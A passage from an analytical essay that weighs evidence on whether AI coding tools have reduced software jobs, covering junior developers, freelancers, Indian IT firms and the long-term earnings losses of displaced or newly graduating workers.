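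Another problem is that two government surveys give different figures for how much employment growth slowed in the industries where coders are concentrated. Crane and Soto's estimates imply a slowdown of 2.7 points, from about 8.5% a year to 5.8%. The much larger survey of employers shows a slowdown of about 5 points in nearly the same industries, from growth of about 4% a year to a fall of 1%. If the employers' figures are right, industry conditions explain more of the slowdown in coder employment, and the part specific to coders in these industries is closer to 1 or 2 points than to 3.6.

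Neither survey shows a collapse in software jobs. Employment at software publishers grew by almost 9% a year before the pandemic and has been flat since ChatGPT's release, while employment in computer systems design, the contracting industry that employs about a third of coders, has shrunk by about 1.3% a year. Bessen's figures for output and productivity imply that the number of software developers grew by about 3% a year from 2022 to 2025. That is faster than Crane and Soto's rate for coders, perhaps because he counted a narrower group.

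### Interest rates, over-hiring, taxes and offshoring

Several other things could have slowed the hiring of coders, and each should leave a different pattern.

| Explanation | When jobs should suffer | Whose jobs should suffer |
|---|---|---|
| Higher interest rates | From March 2022, easing as rates fall | All kinds of staff at companies that rely on cheap finance |
| Over-hiring in 2021 and 2022 | Once, until staffing returns to its old trend | Staff at the companies that grew most |
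| Tax treatment of software wages | From 2022 until the rule changed | Developers more than their colleagues, only in the United States |
| Offshoring | Gradually | American developers, with matching growth abroad |
| AI | Later, and more as tools improve | Developers in every country, especially at companies that use AI |

Higher interest rates make investors less willing to fund companies that aren't yet profitable. If such a company cuts salespeople and developers equally, the comparison path falls too, so Crane and Soto's method removes the effect. The method would not remove it if the company cut developers first because they were working on products that would not earn money for years. This explanation is less likely in banking or manufacturing, where coders also fell behind.

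Software employers clearly over-hired during the pandemic. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Software engineering job openings hit five-year low?* compares software with banking and finance, which had the second-largest hiring boom of the pandemic, and finds that software hired more frantically and then cut back harder. Laura Ullrich, an economist at the job site Indeed, told CIO Dive that overstaffing after the pandemic was partly to blame for weak technology hiring in late 2025. Crane and Soto also found that total employment in coder-heavy industries was close to its pre-pandemic trend, as one would expect after a correction.

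Over-hiring is a less convincing explanation for coders themselves. Their number had only just returned to its pre-pandemic trend by late 2022, so there was no obvious surplus. A one-time correction also should not have produced a gap that was still widening in mid-2024.

The tax change is harder to separate from AI because it affected developers more than their colleagues. Until 2022, an American company could deduct developers' wages from its taxable income in the year it paid them. From 2022, a law passed in 2017 required companies to spread the deduction for research, including most software development, over five years. A start-up that earned $1 million and spent it all on developers would previously have owed no tax. If it could deduct only a fifth of the wages in the first year, it would owe tax on $800,000 despite having made no profit.

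Crane and Soto cite two studies of the tax change. One found that companies cut research spending, and the other found no cut in internal research. Coders also fell behind in industries that do relatively little software research, which is evidence against tax being the main cause. Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic research in 2025, so if tax had been the main problem, hiring should have recovered strongly by now.

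Nobody has ruled out offshoring as an explanation. If a bank moves programming to India and keeps its other staff in Ohio, coding employment falls below the comparison path just as it would if AI had done the work. In one of Crane and Soto's historical examples, employment of data-entry clerks fell below its path from the 1990s, possibly because of both the internet and offshoring, and the method cannot separate their effects. AI could also have the opposite effect on American jobs if companies first use it to do the routine work they had been sending abroad.

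### Danish workers who used chatbots

A more direct way to look for AI's effect is to compare people and companies that use it with those that don't. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, made this comparison in Denmark, where the national statistics office can link survey answers to monthly records of pay and hours. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in eleven occupations, including software development. The records run to December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release.

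Humlum and Vestergaard found that chatbots' effects on workers' earnings and hours were close to zero, and ruled out average changes of more than 2% in either direction. (An earlier version, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), put the limit at 1%.) Workers who used chatbots with their employer's encouragement earned about 9% more than similar workers who had neither used them nor been encouraged to, but they had already earned more before chatbots existed, and the estimates allow for this. Total hours at workplaces that encouraged chatbots also changed by no more than 2% relative to other workplaces.

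For comparison, a loss of 3 percentage points of growth a year would add up to about 6% over two years. The Danish data rule out an effect that large at the average workplace that encouraged AI, but not for software developers alone. Humlum and Vestergaard found no significant effect on developers, although the range of uncertainty is wider for a single occupation.

The comparison also misses anything that affects users and non-users equally. If every software company slowed its hiring because it expected AI to improve, companies that used chatbots would look no different from those that didn't. Humlum and Vestergaard think such effects were small, partly because 99.5% of workers who didn't use chatbots said AI had not affected their earnings. But the survey went to people who already had jobs in these occupations, so it left out those whom companies had decided not to hire.

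Workers also used AI less than they do today. Even where employers encouraged chatbots, paid for them and trained staff to use them, only 28% of workers used them every day. Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, two months after the study's records end. The study is good evidence that chatbots alone had little effect on pay or employment in their first two years, but it provides little evidence about agents.

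### Unemployment among exposed workers

In March 2026 Anthropic published a study by Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory that looked for people who had lost their jobs and not found new ones. They first measured each occupation's exposure to AI, based on what language models could do in theory and what people used Claude for at work. Uses that automated work counted fully, and uses that complemented a worker counted half. Computer programmers were the most exposed occupation, with 75% of their work covered.

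Massenkoff and McCrory used the same household survey as Crane and Soto to compare unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers and the 30% with no measured exposure. The difference has barely changed since late 2022. They estimate that their method would detect an increase of about 1 percentage point in that difference, so they would have noticed if unemployment in the exposed group had doubled from 3% to 6%, as the national rate doubled in the recession of 2007 to 2009.

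They could easily have missed a serious problem confined to programmers. The most exposed quarter of workers also includes customer service representatives, data-entry clerks and financial analysts. If programmers are 3.7% of all workers and all of them are in that quarter, they make up about 15% of it. If unemployment rose only among programmers, it would have to rise by nearly 7 points, or almost 400,000 people, to raise the whole group's rate by 1 point.

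A programmer who becomes a teacher or gives up looking for work doesn't count as unemployed either. So the result is compatible with Crane and Soto's 500,000 missing jobs, because companies could have failed to create those jobs without making many people unemployed. Anthropic also has an interest in the answer, and its exposure measure relies on how people use its own product. But the unemployment figures come from a public survey, so other economists can check them.

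### Job openings and hiring in 2026

Job advertisements provide more recent data. Indeed's index of American software job postings fell by more than half in 2022 and 2023, then levelled off. The company's research group reported that software postings rose by 0.8% in the year to late January 2026, while postings in three other technology categories fell by 10% to 14% (Indeed Hiring Lab, 2026).

Software job postings then picked up. In April they were 14% higher than a year earlier, and more than 47% of them mentioned AI, according to Fortune (2026). Indeed Hiring Lab reported that by June they had risen almost 15% since the launch of Claude Code in February 2025, while job postings overall had fallen 7%. Jobs with AI in the title accounted for 37% of the increase in software postings over the year to May. But software postings were still 27.5% below their pre-pandemic level.

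If better coding agents were quickly replacing developers, postings should not have risen like this. However, the starting date makes the recovery look larger than it was. Indeed's figures imply that the index fell from about 68 in late January 2025 to about 63 when Claude Code launched a month later. Measured from January, the increase to June 2026 would be about 7%, unless Indeed revised the series in between.

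The recovery may since have stalled. *State of the tech job market* (Rachitsky, 2026), published on 10 November, uses figures from a service that tracks openings at more than 9,000 technology companies worldwide. Openings for engineers grew by 29% in 2024, 15% in 2025 and only 2.5% over the past year, and there are now fewer than in March. The wider American job market was getting stronger at the time, with openings of all kinds reaching 7.7 million in October (Indianapolis Business Journal, *Job openings reach 7.7M, most in 2-plus years*, 2026).

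Actual hiring looks worse. Rachitsky's other source, which follows the careers of 124 million professionals, shows that American companies hired about 113,000 software engineers in the year to April 2026. Hiring has fallen every year since its 2022 peak of 239,000. But hiring can halve while employment grows, if fewer people leave their jobs, because an engineer who moves from one company to another counts as a hire without adding to the number of engineers.

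Since January 2024, engineering openings have risen by 44% while hires have fallen by 17%. Rachitsky concludes that good engineers are becoming harder to recruit. But his data on openings is worldwide while his data on hires covers only the US, so companies moving engineering jobs abroad would produce the same gap. Companies may also be advertising jobs they are in no hurry to fill.

Openings for product managers, who decide what a software team should build, have grown by 56% since the start of 2023, compared with 43% for engineers. Product managers' share of hiring in five core technology roles has also risen, from 16% in 2021 to 21%. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI has made writing code cheaper but has done little to replace the people who choose what to write.

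These 2026 figures make a sudden collapse in the first half of the year unlikely. But none of them separates companies that use coding agents from companies that don't, so they can't show whether agents caused the spring recovery, the later stall or neither.

### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

In February 2026 Block, the company behind Square and Cash App, announced it would lay off 4,000 people. Its founder, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made it possible to work in "smaller and flatter teams" and pointed to improvements in models in late 2025. If he was right, this was a clear case of AI replacing workers.

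Narayanan and Kapoor call it "AI washing" when a company blames AI for job cuts it had other reasons to make. Block's workforce had more than tripled during the pandemic, and the company was under heavy financial pressure. A data scientist there, who turned down a 75% raise to stay, said she had seen "very limited gains in productivity" from AI.

They make the same charge about Snap, which cut about 1,000 jobs in April. Its chief executive, Evan Spiegel, mainly cited AI, but an activist investor had been demanding savings, and the cuts included 150 jobs of various kinds in the augmented reality division. If AI had been the reason, one would expect Snap to have cut programmers across the company instead. When Intuit cut 3,000 jobs in May, newspapers linked the cuts to its new deals with AI companies, but its chief executive said that "none of it had to do with AI".

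Official filings contain almost no layoffs attributed to AI. Since March 2025, New York has asked companies that report mass layoffs to tick a box if AI was a cause. By late May 2026 only Nespresso had done so, for 46 of the about 25,000 workers covered by the filings. But companies have little to gain from ticking the box and may attract unwanted attention if they do, whereas a chief executive may impress investors by crediting AI.

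Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a *Harvard Business Review* survey of more than 1,000 executives worldwide. Of these, 21% had made large staff cuts because of what they expected AI to do, and another 39% had made smaller ones. Only 2% had made large cuts because of AI they had already put to use. This is good evidence that companies are exaggerating what AI can do now. It is weaker evidence that AI isn't causing job losses, since people laid off in anticipation of AI have still lost their jobs because of it. If the expectation proves wrong, the company may hire again, though not necessarily the same people.

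AI can also lead to job losses when a company cuts staff to free up money for it. Atlassian, for example, cut staff partly to fund investment in AI. In such cases, the employees' work may still need doing.

The argument about AI washing matters little for the total number of software jobs. Block, Snap and Intuit cut about 8,000 jobs between them. Even if all of those jobs were coding jobs and AI caused every cut, they would amount to 0.14% of American coders. Yearly hiring of software engineers has fallen by 126,000 since its peak, about sixteen times the number of jobs those companies cut. Companies don't have to announce that they are hiring fewer people or give a reason.

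## Have junior developers lost more than senior ones?

Young developers have lost far more than experienced ones. Since late 2022, the number of American software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by about a fifth in the payroll records of ADP, which handles pay for roughly one in six American workers. The next-youngest groups have shrunk modestly, and the number of older developers has grown. Employers have cut junior jobs mostly by hiring fewer young people rather than by dismissing them. It is less certain how much of the change AI has caused.

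### The Stanford payroll study

The main evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a Stanford University study that followed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month from January 2021 to June 2026. It included only firms that used the payroll provider ADP for the whole period, so that firms joining or leaving ADP could not distort the trend. However, this leaves out new companies.

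The researchers ranked occupations by AI exposure, using GPT-4's ratings of how far a language model could take over each task, and divided them into five groups. Software developers are in the most exposed group, along with accountants, customer service representatives and, less obviously, chief executives. Cleaners and forklift drivers are in the least exposed group. The researchers also used Anthropic's records of what people ask Claude to do, which distinguish uses that automate work from uses that complement it.

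Across all ages, they found no sign of widespread job losses. Total employment at these firms rose by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. If the exposed occupations had kept pace, every 100 jobs would have become 110. Instead they became 89, which is 19% fewer:

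1 − 0.89/1.10 = 0.19

Experienced workers show no comparable gap. By the same measure, the gap for young workers was 15% in July 2025. An earlier version of the study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), gave 16%, but that calculation adjusts for changes at each firm, so the two figures don't form a single series.

A loss of this size barely shows in the totals because the group is small. According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), workers aged 22 to 25 held 7.4% of the jobs in a similar ADP sample, and about 57% of those jobs were in the two most exposed groups. The missing jobs are therefore less than 1% of all jobs at these firms.

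### Fewer hires, not more dismissals

A company can shrink its junior staff without dismissing anyone. Suppose it employs 25 developers of each age from 22 to 25 and recruits only 22-year-olds. Every year 25 people turn 26 and leave the age group, so the company must hire 25 more to keep the group at 100. If it hires 22 a year instead, the group shrinks to 88 after four years.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found something similar. Since 2022, workers of all ages have become less likely to leave their employers. Among young workers, departures fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones. Hiring also slowed everywhere, but after 2022 hiring of young people in exposed occupations fell behind hiring of their peers elsewhere.

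Some economists think the slow job market explains this without AI. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘It’s not going away’*, reports that Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo blames an economy in which companies do little hiring or firing. Such an economy hurts newcomers most, and it may hurt workers aged 22 to 25 more in exposed occupations than in others because those occupations recruit many new graduates. But the Stanford team found a similar gap in occupations with few graduates, and among workers aged 18 to 21, so a general slowdown is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

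In the year to July 2026, employment of people aged 26 to 30 fell by 2.1% in highly exposed occupations and rose by 1.8% in the least exposed, according to *Canaries Dashboard*, a monthly update from Richardson, ADP's chief economist. Some of that fall may be because these occupations took on fewer young workers in 2023 and 2024, and those smaller groups have since moved into this age range. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab also sees faint signs of the same pattern up to age 34. Ageing can't explain it among people aged 30 to 34, because anyone who was 25 or younger in November 2022 is still under 30.

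Pay has changed much less than employment. Young recruits' starting pay shows no clear link with AI exposure. But the study's records cover only base pay, so they would not show cuts to the bonuses and company shares that developers may also receive.

### Figures for software developers

Brynjolfsson and colleagues chart developers separately but don't give a percentage for them in the text. Building in Public's *Pulling Up the Ladder* (2026), a newsletter about making software, reports that the number of developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen nearly 20% from its late-2022 peak. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) also reports a 20% fall. The decline may now be somewhat larger, since employment of young people across all exposed occupations fell another 3% in the year to July 2026.

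Younger developers have lost more than older ones. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard* shows large declines in employment for developers aged 22 to 25, modest ones for the next-youngest groups and growth for the rest. Job advertisements follow a similar pattern. According to Tech Times UK, the recovery in software postings has come mainly from senior and AI-related roles. In *Young workers were sold the idea that AI would let anyone do*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that postings for beginners fell by 27% in four years while senior developers' pay jumped. The 27% fall is weaker evidence than it looks because software postings of every kind fell heavily in 2022 and 2023.

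Although the youngest developers have lost the largest share of their jobs, they probably don't account for most of the jobs missing from the profession. Crane and Soto's figures imply that there are roughly 550,000 fewer coders than if earlier growth had continued. If 7.4% of coders were aged 22 to 25, as in ADP's sample of all workers, there were about 430,000 of them in 2022. Growth of 4% a year would have raised that to about 480,000 three years later, whereas a 20% fall would leave about 340,000. The difference, 140,000, is about a quarter of the shortfall. This rough estimate suggests that many of the missing jobs would have gone to people over 25, whose numbers have grown more slowly than they otherwise would have.

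Young developers who find work have not had to accept lower base pay. After ChatGPT's release, their pay grew somewhat faster than older developers' pay, though the difference has since narrowed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that companies may have cut back mainly on lower-paid recruits, which would increase average pay even if no individual developer's pay rose.

### How much of the gap is due to AI?

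The researchers call their findings descriptive and don't claim to have measured AI's effect. They did check whether other differences between occupations could explain the gap. The table shows, in percentage points, how much employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25 differed between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations. The 19% above measures something slightly different.

| What the comparison allows for | Firms tracked since 2018 | Firms tracked since 2021 |
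|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Share of graduates | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| All three together | −8.0 | −5.1 |

Interest rates make little difference. Occupations that are very sensitive to them, such as construction, tend to have low exposure to AI. But the sensitivity measure predates 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss some of the effect on software companies that depended on cheap finance.

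Among firms tracked since 2021, the gap is still 19.0 points when the researchers exclude computer occupations and 16.6 points when they exclude technology firms. Pandemic over-hiring by software companies and the tax treatment of developers' wages therefore can't explain the pattern across the economy, though they could explain part of what happened to developers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen wrote in a February 2026 note, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, that the "precipitous decline" in employment of young software developers had various causes.

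Education is the most serious problem for the AI explanation. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation cuts the gap by half or more, and only one of the four adjusted estimates, the 9.1 points, is even weakly significant. Something may have hurt young graduates in general, such as pandemic disruption to their schooling. But AI may be best at what people learn in formal education, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. The data can't be used to tell which is right, because no occupation in the fifth least exposed to AI has more than 35% graduates. In occupations where over 70% of workers have degrees, employment of young people fell overall, and exposure made less difference. Since many developers are graduates, young developers' losses may partly reflect a bad market for all young graduates.

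Some of the divergence also predates ChatGPT. Early in the pandemic, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose relative to the least exposed, by about 13 points by mid-2020. It has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the pandemic rise, and had roughly done so by ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The remaining 17 came afterwards and are hard to explain as a return to normal.

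A stricter test compares more and less exposed young workers at the same firm in the same month, which removes anything that affects the whole firm equally. In the latest data, employment fell by about 7% in the most exposed fifth of occupations and about 11% in the next fifth, relative to the least exposed. When the researchers restrict the test to firms with more young workers, the decline for the most exposed fifth is about 5% and no longer statistically significant. That estimate was about 11% in the original version of the study, before they improved how they match workers to occupations. The February note also found that, with this adjustment, the decline became significant only in 2024. AI is a more plausible cause from then on than in 2023, when few companies were making much use of it.

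The gap is much smaller in national data. In the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, the difference between the most and least exposed fifths was 2.2 points from 2022 to 2024, compared with 13.2 points in the ADP data, and the true difference in the survey could be zero. ADP's sample has too many large firms and very few with fewer than ten employees, so some young people may have found work at small companies that the study doesn't cover.

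However, the two sources match closely in professional, information and financial services, where the gap is 21 points in the survey and 23 in ADP's data. They differ mainly in education, health and public administration. The study is therefore more reliable for software developers, many of whom work in the sectors where the sources match, than for young workers as a whole.

### Do firms that use AI hire fewer juniors?

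If AI is the cause, junior jobs should fall most at firms that adopt it. Seyed Mahdi Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger tested this with American résumés and job postings. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's summary, junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted generative AI compared with firms that didn't, while senior employment hardly changed. The fall was concentrated in the occupations most exposed to AI. Employers also increasingly dropped tasks that AI can do from their advertisements for junior jobs.

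This is closer to direct evidence than a comparison of occupations, because it links the loss of junior jobs to firms that use AI. But firms choose whether to adopt AI, and a company that wants to cut costs might buy AI tools and stop hiring graduates at the same time, without one decision causing the other.

Humlum and Vestergaard found the same divergence by age in Denmark as in the United States, but it was no greater at firms that encouraged workers to use AI. This suggests that something other than AI was holding back young Danes, at least before coding agents arrived. However, encouraging staff to use a chatbot is a smaller step than reorganising work around AI.

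ADP's records are anonymous, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not identify which firms had adopted AI. Instead, they grouped states by how much people there use Claude. Employment of young people in the most exposed occupations fell by about 19% in the states with the heaviest use and fell least in those with the lightest. This is consistent with AI causing the decline, but the states with the heaviest use probably also have many technology companies.

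Remote work is the main rival explanation for the loss of junior jobs in particular, since beginners are harder to train at a distance. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that remote work accounted for the apparent effect of AI on juniors' share of hiring. When the Stanford team ran nearly the same analysis on ADP's data, AI exposure still predicted a fall in that share and remote work did not. The disagreement may come from the data, since Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and judged seniority by role, while the Stanford team used payroll records and judged it by age.

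*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) examines June, July and August 2026, when new graduates enter the job market. Unemployment among recent graduates did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. The result was the same when the count included people who wanted a job but had stopped looking.

A graduate who can't get a programming job may take a worse one and never count as unemployed. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, grouped new graduates by degree, so it could include people who never entered the occupation they trained for. For those with the most exposed degrees, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors. A 5-point fall in one group could easily be too small to stand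 out in a household survey of all graduates.

### Codified and tacit knowledge

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces codified knowledge and complements tacit knowledge. Codified knowledge is what people can write down and teach, such as the syntax of a programming language or the standard way to sort a list. Tacit knowledge comes from practice. A senior developer might know that a billing system fails at the end of the month if someone changes the order of two steps, although nobody wrote that down. Language models learn mostly from text, so they are strongest in the codified knowledge that a new graduate brings to a job. An experienced developer can use the same model to write code faster and still supply the judgement it lacks.

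Anthropic's usage records provide the best support for this idea. The researchers compared occupations by how often people hand tasks over to Claude completely. Where this automating use was one standard deviation higher, employment grew about 10 percentage points less at ages 22 to 25 and about 4 points less at 26 to 30, with almost no difference after 50. Complementary use had no clear link with young people's employment, but was associated with slightly faster employment growth among workers over 40. Interest rates and remote work would not obviously produce this pattern.

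The researchers also had a language model score 7,514 job titles for codified and tacit knowledge. Young people's employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely heavily on codified knowledge, and older people's grew faster where tacit knowledge matters more. Only the result for tacit knowledge remains significant after an adjustment for education. For developers, the test is partly circular, because the researchers instructed the model to treat programming as codified knowledge.

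Tacit knowledge may not protect senior developers for long. AI companies now train coding models partly through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error that is closer to how people gain experience than to how they learn from textbooks. Models still lack much of senior developers' judgement, as METR found when it asked models to design new evaluations, but further training could change this.

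### Who will train the next senior developers?

Senior developers start as juniors, and employers have usually trained juniors in exchange for routine work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that AI may be automating the easily checked tasks that used to justify hiring beginners. They cite theoretical work by Enrique Ide on how knowledge passes between generations and by Luis Garicano and Luis Rayo on when apprenticeships remain viable.

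As an invented example, suppose a junior developer costs a company $130,000 a year, including the time that seniors spend on training, and does routine work worth $110,000. The company loses $40,000 over two years. If the developer then produces $20,000 a year more than they cost, the company recovers the loss in two more years. Now suppose AI can do half of the routine work for a tenth of the price. The junior's work is then worth only $60,500 a year to the company, the loss over two years is $139,000, and recovering it takes about seven years, by which time many developers would have left.

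A junior developer could in principle share the cost by accepting lower pay. In this example, the salary would have to fall by about $50,000 a year to restore the original terms. ADP's data show no sign of such a cut in base pay, which may be one reason companies have reduced hiring instead.

Each company also has a reason to leave training to others, because it can offer a higher salary to someone a competitor has trained. If every company does this, there will eventually be too few experienced developers, even though each company made a sensible choice. An industry-wide levy or a public subsidy for training could help, because companies would no longer bear the whole cost of training staff who later leave.

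The shortage would take a long time to appear. Suppose developers work for 40 years and become senior after ten, and the number entering the profession each year falls permanently by 19%. The number of seniors would not change for the first ten years. It would be about 6% lower after 20 years and 19% lower after 40. Once companies noticed the shortage, they would need another ten years to train replacements.

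This forecast could be wrong if juniors learn faster with AI, perhaps by using it as a tutor, or if more people enter the profession later in life. Juniors might also learn less, since someone who hands difficult bugs to Claude gets less practice solving them.

If models keep improving, a shortage of senior developers may not matter, because AI may be able to do their work by then. If AI stopped at today's level, companies would still have the tools that make juniors less worthwhile to hire, but they would also still need experienced people to supervise those tools.

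## Who else pays, and who gains?

Automated coding also hurts freelancers and outsourced workers in India, who often have less protection than employees of American companies. Graduates who can't get a first programming job may earn less for a decade, and governments then collect less tax from them. Automation benefits software buyers, employers, AI companies, some experienced developers and people who can now build software without training. Economists have measured some of these effects directly but can only infer others, especially the long-term ones, from older studies of recessions and layoffs.

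### Freelancers

Clients on platforms such as Upwork hire freelancers by the project, so they can switch to ChatGPT without dismissing anyone, and demand can fall quickly. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a study that compared postings for work that AI can easily automate with postings for more manual work, before and after ChatGPT's release. Relative to manual work, postings fell by 21% for software and web development, 30% for writing and 10% for engineering.

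The same review reports that web developers completed more tasks and earned more on average after ChatGPT's release. *AI and Jobs* (2023) suggests how AI can help freelancers in one line of work and hurt those in another. Until AI's ability in a line of work reaches what the study calls an inflection point, it mainly makes freelancers more productive, and clients buy more from them. Beyond that point, it replaces them. If this is right, web developers' early gains are a poor guide to 2026, because the models have improved so much since then.

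Experience may protect freelancers less than it protects employees. *From Producing to Validating* (2026) summarises research in which freelancers in occupations exposed to AI lost contracts and earnings, and top-rated freelancers did no better than the rest. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) cites a finding that in work that complements AI, such as machine-learning programming, demand rose for skilled freelancers and fell for novices. A good reputation may help only in work that AI can't yet do well.

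The latest figures come from OpenAI and Upwork, which both sell products to these clients. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) compares Upwork postings from the first halves of 2025 and 2026. Web development's share of all postings fell by 1.98 percentage points, the largest fall of any category. Mobile development had the largest rise, 2.27 points. Software testing gained 0.58 points, and scripts and utilities lost 0.35. Together these four categories gained about half a point, so clients seem to be hiring freelancers for different kinds of programming rather than ceasing to hire them. But the shares don't show whether the total number of postings fell.

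Some freelancers are benefiting from the change. Fixed-price projects that involve AI have budgets about 52% higher than other projects of the same type posted in the same month, although they tend to combine slightly more tasks.

*Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) reports interviews with 30 freelancers in Bangladesh. Of the nine who worked in software development, five used AI, five said it was replacing work, and four were in both groups. A graphic designer said AI needs at most 15 minutes to make a logo that used to take three to five days. Thirty interviews can't show how common such experiences are, but they illustrate a problem with being paid by the project. A freelancer who works faster gains only until competitors start using the same tool and cut their prices, while an employee who works faster still draws the same salary, at least for a while.

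### Outsourced software workers in India

India's five largest IT services companies employ more than a million people, many of whom write, test and maintain software for clients abroad. They added 16,055 people between April and September 2026, compared with 3,097 in the same months of 2025, according to Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* (2026). The 2025 figure was low mainly because Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), the largest of the five, had decided to lay off nearly 20,000 people, so the comparison exaggerates the recovery. The 2026 increase is less than 1.6% of the companies' combined workforce. The rating agency Crisil expects little growth in staff numbers this financial year or next, according to Sangeetha G's *Mass Hiring in the IT Sector a Thing of Past* (2026).

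Figures for a single quarter can mislead. HCLTech lost 3,292 employees between April and June, its sharpest fall in at least five quarters, according to *HCLTech Workforce Declines 3,292 in Q1* (2026). It added 6,450 in the next three months, bringing its workforce to a record 230,339, according to Free Press Journal's *HCLTech Adds 6,450 Employees In September Quarter* (2026).

Mathrubhumi's *Indian IT Headcount Falls 3% in 2026* (2026) reports that Indian IT staff numbers fell 3% that year, based on data from the staffing firm Xpheno. The companies' own totals are better evidence for the five largest firms, but Xpheno may be counting a different group of workers.

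In India, the burden may fall on older workers than in the United States. Beginners made up 60% to 65% of the additional staff, according to the research firm UnearthInsight, and TCS took on 10,000 of them between July and September (Dhruvaraj, 2026, *TCS adds 4,458 employees in Q2, on boards 10,000 freshers*). Neeti Sharma, who runs the staffing firm TeamLease Digital, told Business Standard that companies are laying off more people than they replace, particularly among workers with five to twelve years' experience in maintenance, manual testing and routine support. She blames AI for part of this. Demand for AI, cloud and security specialists is growing by about 16% a year, but the people losing their jobs may not have those skills. Her account is one executive's view of the market and does not measure AI's effect.

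Clients are pushing for lower prices. Dhruvaraj (2026), in *India’s IT firms hold margins as AI gains offset cost pressures*, quotes HCLTech saying it could "very effectively offset the AI-related deflation". Between July and September, TCS and Infosys kept their operating margins at 24% and 21%, and the other three companies increased theirs. The companies credited AI and tighter cost control. If clients pay less for each project and the companies keep their margins, they must be spending less on each project, and most of that spending is on people. The workers' loss would then be mostly jobs the companies would otherwise have created, which headcount reports can't show.

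### How a missed first job becomes a lasting loss

The early years of a career matter more than their low pay suggests. Von Wachter (2020), in *The Persistent Effects of Initial Labor Market Conditions for Young Adults*, notes that a typical American worker has about seven employers in the first ten years and roughly doubles their earnings. Much of the increase comes from moving to companies that pay better. Someone who starts at a worse company has more catching up to do, and may also learn less there or learn things that only that employer values. Changing companies gets harder with age, as people buy homes and start families.

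Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Heisz (2012), in *The Short- and Long-Term Career Effects of Graduating in a Recession*, matched Canadian university records to two decades of tax and payroll data. They compared the earnings of men who graduated between 1976 and 1995 when youth unemployment in their province was high with the earnings of those who graduated when it was low. A typical recession raised that rate by 5 percentage points, and men who graduated in one earned about 9% less at first. The gap halved within five years and closed after ten. Over those ten years, they lost about 5% of what they would otherwise have earned.

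Losses varied widely around the average. Graduates whose university and subject predicted the lowest pay lost 8% of their ten-year earnings, while those with the highest predicted pay lost less than 2% and caught up within two to four years. The lowest group never fully recovered because they stayed at lower-paying companies. Working for worse employers accounts for up to 40–50% of the lasting losses.

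Kahn (2010), in *The long-term labor market consequences of graduating from college*, followed white American men who graduated between 1979 and 1989 for up to two decades. Her estimates are larger than the Canadian ones. According to The New Republic's *What's the Cost of Graduating in 2009?*, each extra point of national unemployment reduced starting wages by 6% to 7%. The Canadian figure is about 1.8% for each point of youth unemployment, but youth unemployment swings more than the overall rate, so a one-point rise in it is a smaller shock. Kahn also had a much smaller sample. Yale Alumni Magazine's *When the bad times roll* reports that recession graduates were still earning 2.5% less after fifteen years. Kahn's explanation in that article is that people who entered their chosen field at once built skills while the others waited.

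### Experienced workers who lose their jobs

Experienced workers usually have more to lose from a layoff. *Long-term earnings losses of high-seniority displaced workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993) uses Pennsylvania's administrative records to track the earnings, from 1974 to 1986, of workers who by 1980 had been with the same employer for at least six years. It compares those who then left companies whose workforce had shrunk by 30% or more with those who stayed with one employer throughout.

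In the 1970s, workers who would lose their jobs in late 1981 earned $2,804 a year less than the comparison group. By 1986 they earned $8,008 less. Jacobson and his colleagues therefore put the loss at about $5,200 a year, or 24% of what these workers used to earn. Across all the displaced workers, the loss after five years was about 25%. More than half of the $5,200 comes from raises that the comparison group got and these workers didn't, so comparing someone's new salary with their old one would miss most of the loss.

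The true loss may be larger. The study left out about a quarter of the long-serving workers who lost their jobs, because they had no later earnings in the state's records. Counting their earnings as zero would add about 15 percentage points to the estimated loss, though some had only moved away or become self-employed.

Even people who found work in the same industry lost a lot, which suggests that much of their value had been specific to one company. Senior developers could suffer in the same way, because much of their tacit knowledge is about one company's systems.

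### When only one occupation stops hiring

A fall in software hiring could cost graduates less than a recession does, since other occupations are still recruiting. In *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline*, Edin, Evans and colleagues (2022) followed Swedes who in 1985 worked in occupations that later shrank by at least a quarter. By 2013 they had earned 2% to 5% less in total than similar workers in other occupations, although those who had been in the lowest-paid third of their occupation lost 8% to 11%. Employers can often shrink an occupation slowly by not replacing people who retire, and many workers had time to move. Swedish retraining may have helped, but the team found similarly modest losses in less precise American data.

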